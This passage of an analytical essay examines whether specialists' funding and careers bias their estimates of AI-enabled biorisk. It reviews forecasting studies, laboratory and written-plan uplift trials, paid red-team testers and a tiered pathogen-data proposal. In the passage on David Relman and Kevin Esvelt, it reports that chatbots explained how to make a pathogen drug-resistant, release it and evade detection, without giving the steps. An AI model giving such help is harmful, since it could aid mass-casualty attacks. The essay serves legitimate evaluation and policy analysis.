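1 / (0.68² + 0.32²) ≈ 1.8

By this measure, SecureBio's large grants came from the equivalent of fewer than two funders. The true figure is somewhat higher because the calculation leaves out company fees and smaller donors. The calculation also combines grants from different years, and SecureBio may not be typical.

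The head of Detection estimated that the work would have started about six months later without OpenAI-affiliated money. He thought that without any money linked to AI companies, raising funds would have been extremely hard, and the division would probably have had to shrink substantially or do work it considered less valuable. He counted money from both Anthropic employees and Coefficient Giving as linked. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic.

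A few donors with ties to AI companies probably pay for more than half of the independent nonprofit work on AI and biology. This rough estimate depends heavily on one organization, and a full list of grants and contracts might change it considerably.

The OpenAI Foundation may soon be the largest of these donors. Granted AI reports that the foundation has committed to giving $1 billion a year across all its causes. If 5 percent of that went to biosecurity, the field would receive $50 million a year, more than Yassif managed in total. The foundation also plans to fund independent testing of AI models. Such grants could go directly to the people who evaluate OpenAI's products, without a separate account like the one SecureBio set up for Detection.

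## Surveys, forecasts and trials that test whether estimates follow stakes

A specialist's career and grants show what they might gain, but finding out whether people with different stakes judge the same question differently requires comparing their answers. Forecasting studies allow this comparison because biologists, biosecurity experts and outsiders answer identical questions. Readers can also group the results of uplift trials by who ran them.

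### The 2025 forecasting study

The largest comparison of this kind came from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, the same questions about the risk from large language models (LLMs). The main question was how likely humans were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Participants also said how their answer would change if AI reached certain abilities or if governments and companies took certain precautions.

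| Situation | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on paper | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger AI safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The institute had invited them because they had predicted world events well, and most presumably had no laboratory or biosecurity program to protect. If professional stakes had pushed the experts strongly in one direction, the two groups' medians should have been further apart.

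This is only moderate evidence against bias, because the expert panel included people from both leading molecular biology laboratories and biosecurity think tanks, and opposite biases could have canceled out. The superforecasters may also have learned about the subject from biosecurity experts' writing.

The institute's summary gives one median for all 46 experts, though separate medians for each kind of expert would help. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. Comparing 11 people with 8 would reveal only a very large difference, and sorting the experts by employer would produce even smaller groups.

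Some of the researchers had stakes of their own. Seth Donoughe, who then led SecureBio's AI group, was a co-author, and the study used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test to measure AI's troubleshooting ability. A finding that experts see a high score as a sign of danger makes the test more valuable. But the participants made the estimates, so any influence would have come through the choice of questions.

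### Why the experts underestimated AI

Most participants thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's test until after 2030. The researchers then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the best team by April 2025.

The simplest explanation for the mistake is ordinary conservatism about how fast AI improves, because the superforecasters also expected AI to take until about 2030, and they had no laboratory skill to defend. Pride might still have made virologists' forecasts further off than the others', since virologists have a reason to believe that no machine can match their skill. Only a breakdown by specialty could show whether it did.

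The jump from 0.3 to 1.5 percent probably matters less than the early arrival of this ability suggests. When the institute surveyed another panel after o3 had passed the test, the median estimate for 2028 was 0.3 percent again, even though AI had met the condition for the 1.5 percent estimate. The second panel included different specialists, and its question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

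The safeguards that companies had added by then may explain part of the gap. People also struggle to predict how they would react to a test result. Someone asked to imagine AI beating the best virologists may picture a machine that excels at everything, then see the real one still making elementary mistakes. Either way, the 1.5 percent figure is a poor measure of what specialists believe now.

### Virologists' predictions of a laboratory trial

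The second panel also made predictions that researchers could check within months. In August 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, was running a trial of how well novices could do laboratory work with and without language models. It asked the institute to collect forecasts of the outcome. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Each predicted what share of novices would complete three core tasks in eight weeks.

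| Group | Predicted success with the internet only | Predicted success with language models too |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel | 12% | 27% |
| *Actual result* | *6.6%* | *5.2%* |

The biosecurity experts' median estimates fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group overestimated how well the novices would do, and the virologists overestimated it the most.

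The typical virologist predicted that nearly a third of novices would succeed with only a search engine. This counts against the theory that virologists exaggerate the difficulty of their work to protect its value, because anyone doing that would have predicted that almost every novice would fail. People who do something every day often forget how hard it is for a beginner, and virologists may have done the same.

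The same figures look different if one asks how much virologists thought AI would add. Going from 30 to 40 percent is an improvement of one third, while the superforecasters expected success to double. In relative terms, virologists therefore gave AI the least credit, which would suit people who want to keep their access to it. It was also closer to what happened, because the models produced no measurable improvement in the share of novices who finished. (A ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual virologists had in mind.)

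The differences between the groups may be due to chance. Virologists' forecasts for novices with language models differed from everyone else's with a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. For novices without language models, the p-value was 0.179. The order of the groups is plausible but not established. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from their data, superforecasters had the lowest forecasts, biosecurity experts the next lowest and virologists the highest in more than three quarters of the draws.

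Of the 15 forecasters who most accurately predicted how novices would perform, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. Their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole panel, though a difference this small among so few people may not be meaningful.

Individuals disagreed much more than that, with the middle half of the panel's estimates running from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 200. The 2025 study found similar medians for experts and superforecasters, so most of this disagreement is probably within each group. A stake that a whole profession shares cannot explain why its members disagree, although their individual employers and funders might.

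Three months later, 65 of the 77 panelists answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and the range of estimates narrowed considerably. Comparing how far each group moved would be a good test of whether specialists with a stake in alarm resisted the reassuring results, but Parry and colleagues report the changes only for the whole panel and for its most accurate members.

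The panelists also thought laboratory skill was only part of the danger. When asked to suppose that a future trial found success rates of 25 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, they raised their median estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7 percent. In their view, a fivefold gain in laboratory success would roughly double the risk. Someone could quote the fivefold gain to alarm the public or the doubling to calm it.

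### How the choice of experts changes the answer

An earlier tournament produced a much larger gap between experts and superforecasters. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams describes forecasts the institute collected in 2022. The median biological risk expert put the chance that an engineered pathogen would wipe out humanity by 2100 at about 1 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.01 percent. For a catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 3 and 0.8 percent.

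Only 14 biological risk experts took part, and these medians come from the seven who answered the final survey. Eight of the 14 were graduate students. The organizers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), and Williams warns that the experts were not representative of their field.

People rarely join such groups if they think extinction is very unlikely, so the 2022 gap looks like a result of selection. In 2025, when the panel included faculty from leading biology laboratories and members of an engineering biology consortium, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers. But the questions had also changed, from extinction to an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, so recruitment may not fully explain the closer agreement.

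The 2022 experts expected more biological weapons attacks killing over 1,000 people by 2050 than the superforecasters did (3.4 compared with 2), but their median forecast for attacks killing over 100,000 was zero. That zero is hard to reconcile with the 3 percent chance they gave of an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or may have had in mind causes that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

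A different approach is to estimate each component of the risk separately, so that others can check each one. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by individuals or very small groups. Its model starts with the number of people who have some scientific training, then estimates how many could make a virus, how many would evade the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

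Righetti put the yearly chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 percent, rising to about 1 percent if AI became good at coaching people in both laboratory work and planning. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1 and 0.6 percent. Righetti's estimates were somewhat higher, but the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty, since Righetti's 90 percent range for the higher figure ran from 0.15 to 13 percent.

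The rise depends on the assumption that AI would enable an additional 10 percent of science graduates to make a flu virus. The Active Site trial, the closest public measurement of this effect, found no such gain from 2025 models. People who accept Righetti's model could therefore still think the danger had not arrived by then.

Few people do this work, and the same names recur. Righetti co-authored the 2025 forecasting study and the Active Site trial. The people Righetti thanks for discussions and interviews include Gopal and Shavit, who have both worked for AI companies, and the skeptic Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Righetti deserves credit for consulting both sides, but the forecasts, the risk model and the trial are not three independent sources.

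### Anonymous interviews

*What are experts in biosecurity worried about?* introduces the views that more than a dozen biosecurity experts gave anonymously in 2024 to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization. The experts generally agreed that AI created new biological risks but disagreed about how large and immediate those risks were. One thought AI might greatly accelerate the danger and that nobody yet had good tools for managing it. Another doubted that AI mattered as much for biosecurity as for other fields. A third compared AI with earlier technologies that had disappointed people and said, "We're in the hype part of that cycle now."

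The host considers catastrophic pandemics one of the world's most pressing problems, thinks powerful AI could make them more likely than ever, and encourages readers to work on them. It does not explain in its introduction to the series how it chose the experts. Biologists who thought the subject overblown would have been less likely to know the organization or accept an invitation. The sample therefore probably leaned toward concern, which makes the skeptical answers more informative than the worried ones.

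Because the interviews were anonymous, they could have shown whether experts adjust their public statements to suit their interests. Some experts expressed doubts, but Olvera and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have published very similar ones under their own names. Comparing each expert's anonymous and signed statements would have provided better evidence, but publishing the comparison might have identified them.

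### The Active Site trial

Results from uplift trials can show whether forecasts were right. Researchers give one group a language model and the internet, give a comparison group only the internet, and measure the difference in performance. By mid-2026 they had published about eleven such trials in biology.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports Active Site's trial, the largest conducted in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI. Participants worked alone over 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus. They received training only in safety and how to use language models. The assessors did not know who had used AI, and the researchers had registered in advance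 how they would measure success.

Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without. The AI group succeeded more often at keeping cells alive, at 69 percent compared with 55 percent, but the difference could be due to chance. Its members also got further on average, and a higher share of them completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became surer that the models would have helped them.

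Hong and colleagues conclude that the AI models did not substantially increase success but brought "a modest performance benefit". Their evidence for that benefit comes mainly from analyses of partial progress and from a statistical model that they fitted after seeing the results. Using that model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit or a small reduction in success.

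Even if AI doubled the true success rate, as the superforecasters expected, the trial would probably have found no significant difference, because so few participants succeeded. Five succeeded without AI, so at least 13 would have had to succeed with it for the difference to be statistically significant on the test the researchers used.

Most of the researchers worked for Active Site. The money probably came partly from AI companies. Two weeks after the last session, Anthropic wrote in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with the pandemic-prevention nonprofit Sentinel Bio. Anthropic did not name the study, but the description fits this one. If so, the sponsors had different interests, and the result did not fully suit any of them. It weakened the case for Sentinel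 Bio's work, and it undercut Anthropic's warnings while making the company's product look safer.

### Do results follow sponsors?

Other trials have involved written plans or simpler laboratory work. In an early trial, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND compared 15 teams planning a hypothetical attack, some with the language models available in summer 2023 and some without. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which has also worked with OpenAI to test models.

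The largest planning trial came from Amazon, which develops its own language models. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 people with limited training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks on paper. The researchers worked for Amazon or for Nemesys Insights, a firm that runs such trials.

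| Trial | Researchers' employer | Participants and task | Result for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2023 models | RAND | 15 teams; written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, testing its own model | 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students; written tasks | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, testing its own model | 8 people; basic laboratory work | No sign of uplift |
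| Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, testing its own models | Written plans, up to two days | Much higher scores, far fewer critical failures |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025 | Los Alamos | 10 novices; basic laboratory work | Slight gain, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Mostly Active Site; probably some AI industry funding | 153 novices; laboratory work | No significant difference in completion |
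| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, testing its own model | 33 participants, biologists with doctorates; written plans | Significant gain, but no fully workable plan |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Amazon and Nemesys Insights, testing a model before release | 139 people with a little biology training; written plans | No material uplift |

Both clear gains in the table come from Anthropic, the company that has warned most insistently about biological risk. Anthropic first reported the 2025 result in May of that year, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards that the result helped to justify. A suspicious reader could therefore conclude that Anthropic's interests shaped its findings.

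The pattern looks different when the trials are sorted by task. The three laboratory trials, run by Anthropic, a government laboratory and a nonprofit, all failed to find a significant gain. Among the written trials, those with 2023 models and GPT-4 found little gain, while Anthropic's later ones found large gains. Better models are an obvious explanation, and Anthropic gives it when contrasting its results with those of 2023.

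The largest gain came in a 2026 study of computer tasks, which Chan and colleagues review. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. In the laboratory, by contrast, similar people with access to good models could rarely finish the tasks.

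Newer models alone do not explain the trials' different results. Amazon's trial took place later than Anthropic's 2025 trial, involved similar work and had many participants, yet it found no material uplift in biology. Amazon's model may have been weaker at biology, and the two companies had different standards for what counts as uplift.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons and amounted to at least a tenth of the scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they used the model to revise one they had already written. Anthropic reported higher scores and fewer critical failures, but its public account gives no such threshold. The same data could therefore count as uplift at one company and not at the other. A developer has some room to choose its answer, though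 less if it sets the standard before seeing the data, as Gupta and colleagues recommend.

Amazon would have preferred to find no uplift, since a finding of uplift means extra work before a release, but its researchers reported material uplift for radiological attacks. The company then retrained the model and updated its filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits. In biology, specialists rated 19 percent of the model-assisted plans as containing expert-quality instruction, well above the company's 10 percent threshold for that measure. Gupta and colleagues published this figure although it sounds bad, which counts somewhat against the idea that they were shielding their employer.

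### Other differences between the trials

A trial's results depend on its participants as well as its models and tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, biologists with doctorates gained 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale, and students gained 0.25. Chan and colleagues argue that people with some university training may benefit more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic tested trained biologists in 2026, while Amazon excluded anyone who had finished a biology degree, so the two companies might have reached different results even with identical models.

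Safeguards also varied between trials. The RAND teams used models that sometimes refused to help, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Active Site provided versions with some or all safeguards removed. Testing with working safeguards measures how dangerous a product is to the public, while testing without them measures what the model could do if someone got around them or a similar model became free to download.

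*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such tests that Righetti and Donoughe helped write, lists further problems with comparison groups. Search engines now include AI answers, so people in the internet-only group may use AI without intending to. Others may cheat, especially if the researchers pay bonuses for good results. Both would make AI look less useful than it is. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people in the comparison group admitted to using AI occasionally for the study, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Real attackers might also persist for much longer than paid student participants.

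The table has only eight trials, and they differ in at least four ways besides their sponsor, so nobody can isolate the sponsor's effect. A clearer test would have one outside team run the same design on several companies' models, with participants from the same pool. Nemesys Insights has come closest, since it worked on both Amazon's trial and the small planning trial for Reflection, in which experts scored each plan on 14 weighted elements. But Reflection compared its model with a rival's, while Amazon compared its own with the internet, so the two results don't measure the same thing.

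### Two readings of a failed experiment

Stakes may influence how people interpret a result more than they influence the result itself. In Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, all eight participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company found no uplift, but it suggested the more alarming interpretation, that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people think. It also acknowledged that the experiment was tiny and the work fairly basic. In the later Active Site trial, which used harder tasks, about 94 percent of participants failed to complete them. Anthropic's employees evidently do not all interpret the evidence the same way, since the company says they debate the size of the risk.

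Skeptics took the Active Site result as confirmation that laboratory work requires skills no chatbot can teach, while others attributed it to the models of the time. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND tried to settle the matter by reviewing participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, focuses on one task that began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer, and ended with work by hand.

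In the original analysis, 56 participants with AI requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which made handwork look like the obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those, while others had chosen the wrong method. Only 29 began their last attempt with a workable plan, so the success rate at the bench was as high as 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice, and the researchers report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

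This conclusion suits SecureBio, which sells tests of models' biological abilities. But another organization collected the records, and anyone with access to them can repeat the count. The weakness in this evidence is that the 29 who planned correctly, most of whom still failed, may also have been the most capable participants, in which case their success rate is a poor guide to how the others would have done with better advice.

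Rodriguez and colleagues expect trials with newer models to find more uplift. The forecasters who had seen the 2025 results expected very little change. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. Repeating the trial would show which prediction is closer, and neither the forecasters nor SecureBio could attribute the outcome to a difference in the task.

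## Specialists who argue against their apparent interest

Some specialists publicly take positions that seem likely to harm their own interests. A virologist may ask for limits on virology, or a paid tester may criticize a client's product. Such statements deserve extra weight only if the speaker really had something to lose.

### Simon Wain-Hobson's campaign

Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, helped sequence the HIV genome in the 1980s. He has campaigned against dangerous gain-of-function research since early 2012, a few months after the argument over the ferret experiments began. In *It's game over for dangerous Gain of Function research*, Wain-Hobson (2025) welcomed President Trump's May 2025 order against such work and saw no harm in it for American science.

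A ban would probably not have stopped any of the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson's own experiments, even though he seemed to be asking governments to restrict his own profession. Academia Europaea's *Simon Wain-Hobson* lists his fields as molecular virology, the AIDS virus and cancer research, whereas the 2012 dispute was about influenza. He had held a tenured post since 1982 and is now an emeritus professor.

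Wain-Hobson's standing among colleagues was at greater risk. Leaders of NIH, which had paid for the ferret experiments, defended them in the *Washington Post* before most virologists had a chance to discuss them. The DisInformation Chronicle, a newsletter that sides with critics of the experiments, reports that Wain-Hobson later compared the article to a "Papal Bull" and said everyone had been scared to debate the matter. If he is right, the silence of virologists who relied on NIH grants is weak evidence that they agreed with NIH, because they had more reason to keep quiet than he did as a tenured scientist in Paris.

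Since 2025 the incentives have reversed. Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, supports the ban, so an American virologist may now risk more by defending the experiments than by attacking them. Wain-Hobson's objections in 2012 probably did him more professional harm than his praise for the president's order, so they are better evidence of his sincerity.

A reputation as a critic is also a stake. The DisInformation Chronicle's *Virologist Simon Wain-Hobson Calls Out Corrupt Journals*, a translated German interview, introduces Wain-Hobson as one of the most prominent critical voices in the debate. Since January 2024 he has written weekly essays for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky research. If he changed his mind, he would lose readers and a public role. That risk cannot explain why he took up the cause, because he had no such role then, but it could affect how he treats new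 evidence.

Wain-Hobson's essay on the president's order, *Sun goes down on dangerous Gain of Folly research*, quotes two studies by scientists who had supported the ferret experiments in 2012. These scientists found that the bird flu viruses H5N1 and H7N9 were unlikely to adapt to people. They are arguably a better example of speaking against interest than Wain-Hobson, because their findings weaken the case for research like theirs. But one of the quoted passages also calls such an adaptation "highly consequential", which a defender of the experiments could cite as a reason to continue.

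In the same essay, Wain-Hobson predicted that the order posed "no risks to US science" and dismissed as "willful nonsense" a virologist's warning that officials could read it to cover routine work. The suspensions then affected tuberculosis research, so the warning was closer to the truth. He had, however, written that he would oppose a ban if it hamstrung research on infectious disease.

All these arguments concern experiments with living viruses. They provide no evidence on whether a chatbot helps an attacker.

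### David Relman and other paid testers

David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who later signed the letter on DNA screening, tested a chatbot for an AI company before its release. One evening in the summer of 2025, the chatbot explained how to make a well-known pathogen resist treatment, how to release the pathogen, and how to avoid being caught. Relman told The New York Times for *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) that the chatbot had answered questions he had not thought to ask. The company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

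Relman risked losing this client and perhaps others, since companies may avoid a tester who talks to newspapers. But he kept to his confidentiality agreement and did not name the company, so readers could not connect his criticism to a particular product. He also has a professorship to fall back on. SecureBio took a greater risk when it criticized OpenAI's model by name.

In other respects the warning served his interests. It supports the case for hiring experts to test models, and he has long advised the government on biological threats. His concern about engineered pathogens also predates the contract, since he helped found the Cambridge Working Group in 2014. He therefore looks more like someone who came to the work already worried than like a skeptic whom the evidence converted.

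Someone who gives something up by speaking is probably sincere but may still be wrong. Outsiders do not know which model Relman tested or how he questioned it. He was also judging a written plan, and his judgment does not establish whether anyone could have carried it out.

Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, has consulted for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he gave the newspaper transcripts from their products and from Google's. This made his clients easy to identify, so he risked more with his criticism than Relman did. He wants AI companies to block more biological information and share it only with approved users. He also says they can't fix a problem unless an expert warns them about it, which is a reason for them to hire experts like him.

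Esvelt has issued such warnings for years, and The New York Times describes him as "something of a Cassandra" in his field. His reputation, like Wain-Hobson's, depends on one side of the argument, so readers would learn more if he said a new model was harmless than if he issued another warning.

The companies replied that the transcripts lacked the detail needed to cause harm, which they had an obvious interest in saying. The newspaper, which disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright, also showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Hanke's opinion is better evidence than Relman's alone, because Hanke did not produce the transcripts he was judging.

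Another scientist, from the Midwest, had obtained a long and partly inaccurate protocol from a Google research tool. He spoke only anonymously because he feared professional reprisal. This suggests that giving such warnings can hurt a scientist's career, though his anonymity protected him.

### The proposal to restrict pathogen data

In February 2025 scientists marked the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, at which biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers then endorsed a call to prevent the use of AI for deliberate harm such as bioweapons development, partly by controlling access to data. A year later Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a specific proposal in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science*. Axios reported that the 100 researchers had endorsed this framework, but they had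 signed the earlier, more general call.

The proposal starts from the fact that AI models learn from examples. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left viral data out of training, and both models performed worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the scientists behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model became better at predicting other such sequences and at identifying coronavirus variants that escape immunity.

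They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but a dataset's level does not depend on the type of laboratory that produced it.

| Level | Data it would cover |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi |
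| BDL-2 | Data on how viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | Data on what makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains |

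BDL-0 data would stay unrestricted, and controls would tighten at each higher level. Data providers might check users' identities, log downloads and watch for unusual activity. For the most sensitive data, approved scientists would send their programs to a secure computer and receive only results that someone had checked. Researchers in England already analyze patients' records this way.

The rules would apply only to new data, so sequences already online would remain there. This is a weakness, because the Evo 2 experiment suggests that a developer can restore some of a model's ability with existing sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues are counting on functional data, meaning measurements of what a genetic change does, being much more useful than sequences alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If future models can do this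 widely, they write, the framework will need revision.

Lynda Stuart, who co-chaired a national study of AI in biology, raised a related objection at a 2025 workshop. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) summarizes her view that withholding data makes a model less useful for developing countermeasures, while a determined attacker can retrain it on other data. But she also said that AI tools could not produce a highly transmissible virus because the necessary data did not exist. Her objection is therefore strongest at BDL-1, where a lot of data is public, and weaker at the top two levels, where an attacker would have fewer substitutes.

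### Access during an outbreak

A more practical objection concerns the first weeks of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a scientist at the University of Virginia, applies the framework to January 2020. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, and vaccine developers were choosing candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Studies of how the virus bound to human cells might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

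Bloomfield and colleagues reply that most data would stay open and that governments should lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be, and an expert panel might not yet have met. The critic admires the proposal but wants an exception that doesn't depend on slow deliberation.

The framework would probably have affected the first genome least, because a sequence without functional data belongs in BDL-1. The functional studies that followed would have been the harder problem. A government could avoid much of the delay by lifting restrictions automatically when a new virus infects people, so that the panel would need to meet only to restore them. But this would release some of the most sensitive data at a dangerous time, so speed and security would still conflict.

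### Who would bear the cost

The twelve authors of the *Science* article differ in how much they would have to give up.

| Main work | Authors | Likely effect on their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Law and health security policy | Bloomfield, Cicero, Hanke, Inglesby, Pannu | Little or none |
| Computing with biological or medical data | Altman, Black, Brandes, Crook, Hernandez-Boussard | Some, if they use new data on viruses |
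| Laboratory biology | Imperiale, Pollack | Most for virologists such as Imperiale |

Four of the twelve (Altman, Imperiale, Inglesby and Pannu) had also signed the earlier call. Two of them work on policy, one on computing and one on viruses. Four people are too few to show how many of the more than 100 signers would face restrictions, but most people at a conference on the governance of biotechnology were presumably open to some rules.

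The policy specialists gave up very little by supporting the proposal, and some of them might advise the panels it would create. The computational biologists' interest is more complicated. They might lose easy access to new data, but Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the data would make it safer to release models openly and reduce the need for built-in safeguards. Part of the burden would then move from people who build models to people who study viruses.

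Scientists who produce the data would also lose professional credit. The Virginia scientist says in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that promotion committees took years to start rewarding openly shared software, and that most would not see a restricted release as a comparable contribution. The scientist was discussing AI tools, but a virologist with a restricted dataset would face the same problem.

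Michael Imperiale is therefore the most informative case among the twelve. He co-wrote the 2023 commentary in which virologists defended gain-of-function methods, and he has now endorsed limits on data from his own field. But the limits are narrow, and approved virologists would keep their access. A virologist might also prefer careful rules that scientists helped write to a ban that politicians impose after an accident. Bloomfield and colleagues make that argument themselves, and the 2026 research policy has made it more persuasive.

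Developers of AI tools have sometimes limited their own products without waiting for rules. The team behind Evo 2, for example, left viral genomes out of its training data. Brian Hie, a Stanford biologist who has worked on Evo, told The New York Times that its latest version could design proteins to fight cancer but might also invent lethal toxins. Admitting this makes regulation more likely, though it also advertises the model's abilities. Leaving out the data is better evidence of sincere concern, because it made the product worse.

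### Colleagues at Johns Hopkins

Black, Cicero, Hanke, Inglesby and Pannu, who co-wrote the data proposal, work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. So does Gigi Gronvall. SEJ reported that she thinks officials intended the 2026 research policy to "put a chill" on infectious disease research. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) had already reported her view that policymakers were worrying about laboratory research when the viruses evolving in nature were far more dangerous.

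The center's director, Tom Inglesby, was another founding member of the Cambridge Working Group and has long been more willing to restrict experiments. He told Bettelheim and Owens that he now wants the government to review the most powerful AI models for serious national security risks. He and Gronvall have the same employer, so affiliation bias cannot explain why they differ.

Gronvall works on policy and has no virus laboratory to protect. Her university, Johns Hopkins, has such laboratories and would lose money and freedom under a broad ban. But it also receives more NIH money than almost any other university, so criticizing a policy that NIH's director champions carries some risk.

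Gronvall and her colleagues seem to disagree more about what to restrict than about what AI can do. When asked at the 2025 workshop whether scientists could design more lethal viruses, on a computer or in a laboratory, Gronvall answered that many gaps in knowledge limited anyone's ability to predict or produce one, according to the National Academies. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that cells and organisms are too complex for scientists to predict how a virus will behave from its genes alone. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's own *AIxBio* page focuses on AI that might help re-create extinct viruses or make new pandemic ones, now or in the near to medium term.

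Gronvall sees gaps in knowledge about dangerous viruses as a harm caused by restricting research. She told the workshop that scientists knew too little about H5N1 partly because it had been so hard to do research on it. Her colleagues see some of the same gaps as a barrier that keeps AI models from learning to design dangerous viruses, and want to control the data that would fill them. Both views can be right, since a measurement that helps a vaccine developer may also help train a dangerous model.

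They also differ over what is practical. Gronvall said that sharing findings only with people who have legitimate purposes would be ideal but extremely difficult. Pannu thinks tiered access can come close enough. Pannu told Axios that the concern was specialized models trained on DNA, not off-the-shelf chatbots, and that experts had repeatedly failed to predict what AI would be able to do. *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025), congressional testimony given two months before the *Science* article, begins with the promise of AI for health, so the tiered-access proposal does not come from someone hostile to the technology.

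Someone could oppose the research policy and support the data proposal without contradiction, because the policy stops certain experiments, while the proposal allows them and controls who receives the results.

### Skeptics who would gain from alarm

Biodefense researchers have an incentive to be alarmed about AI, especially since federal budget requests for biodefense fell by nearly half in 2025, according to The New York Times. Some still play down part of the risk. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York who once worked at a Defense Department laboratory, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and doubted that an amateur could take one apart and put it back together, but he worried about experienced people using AI.

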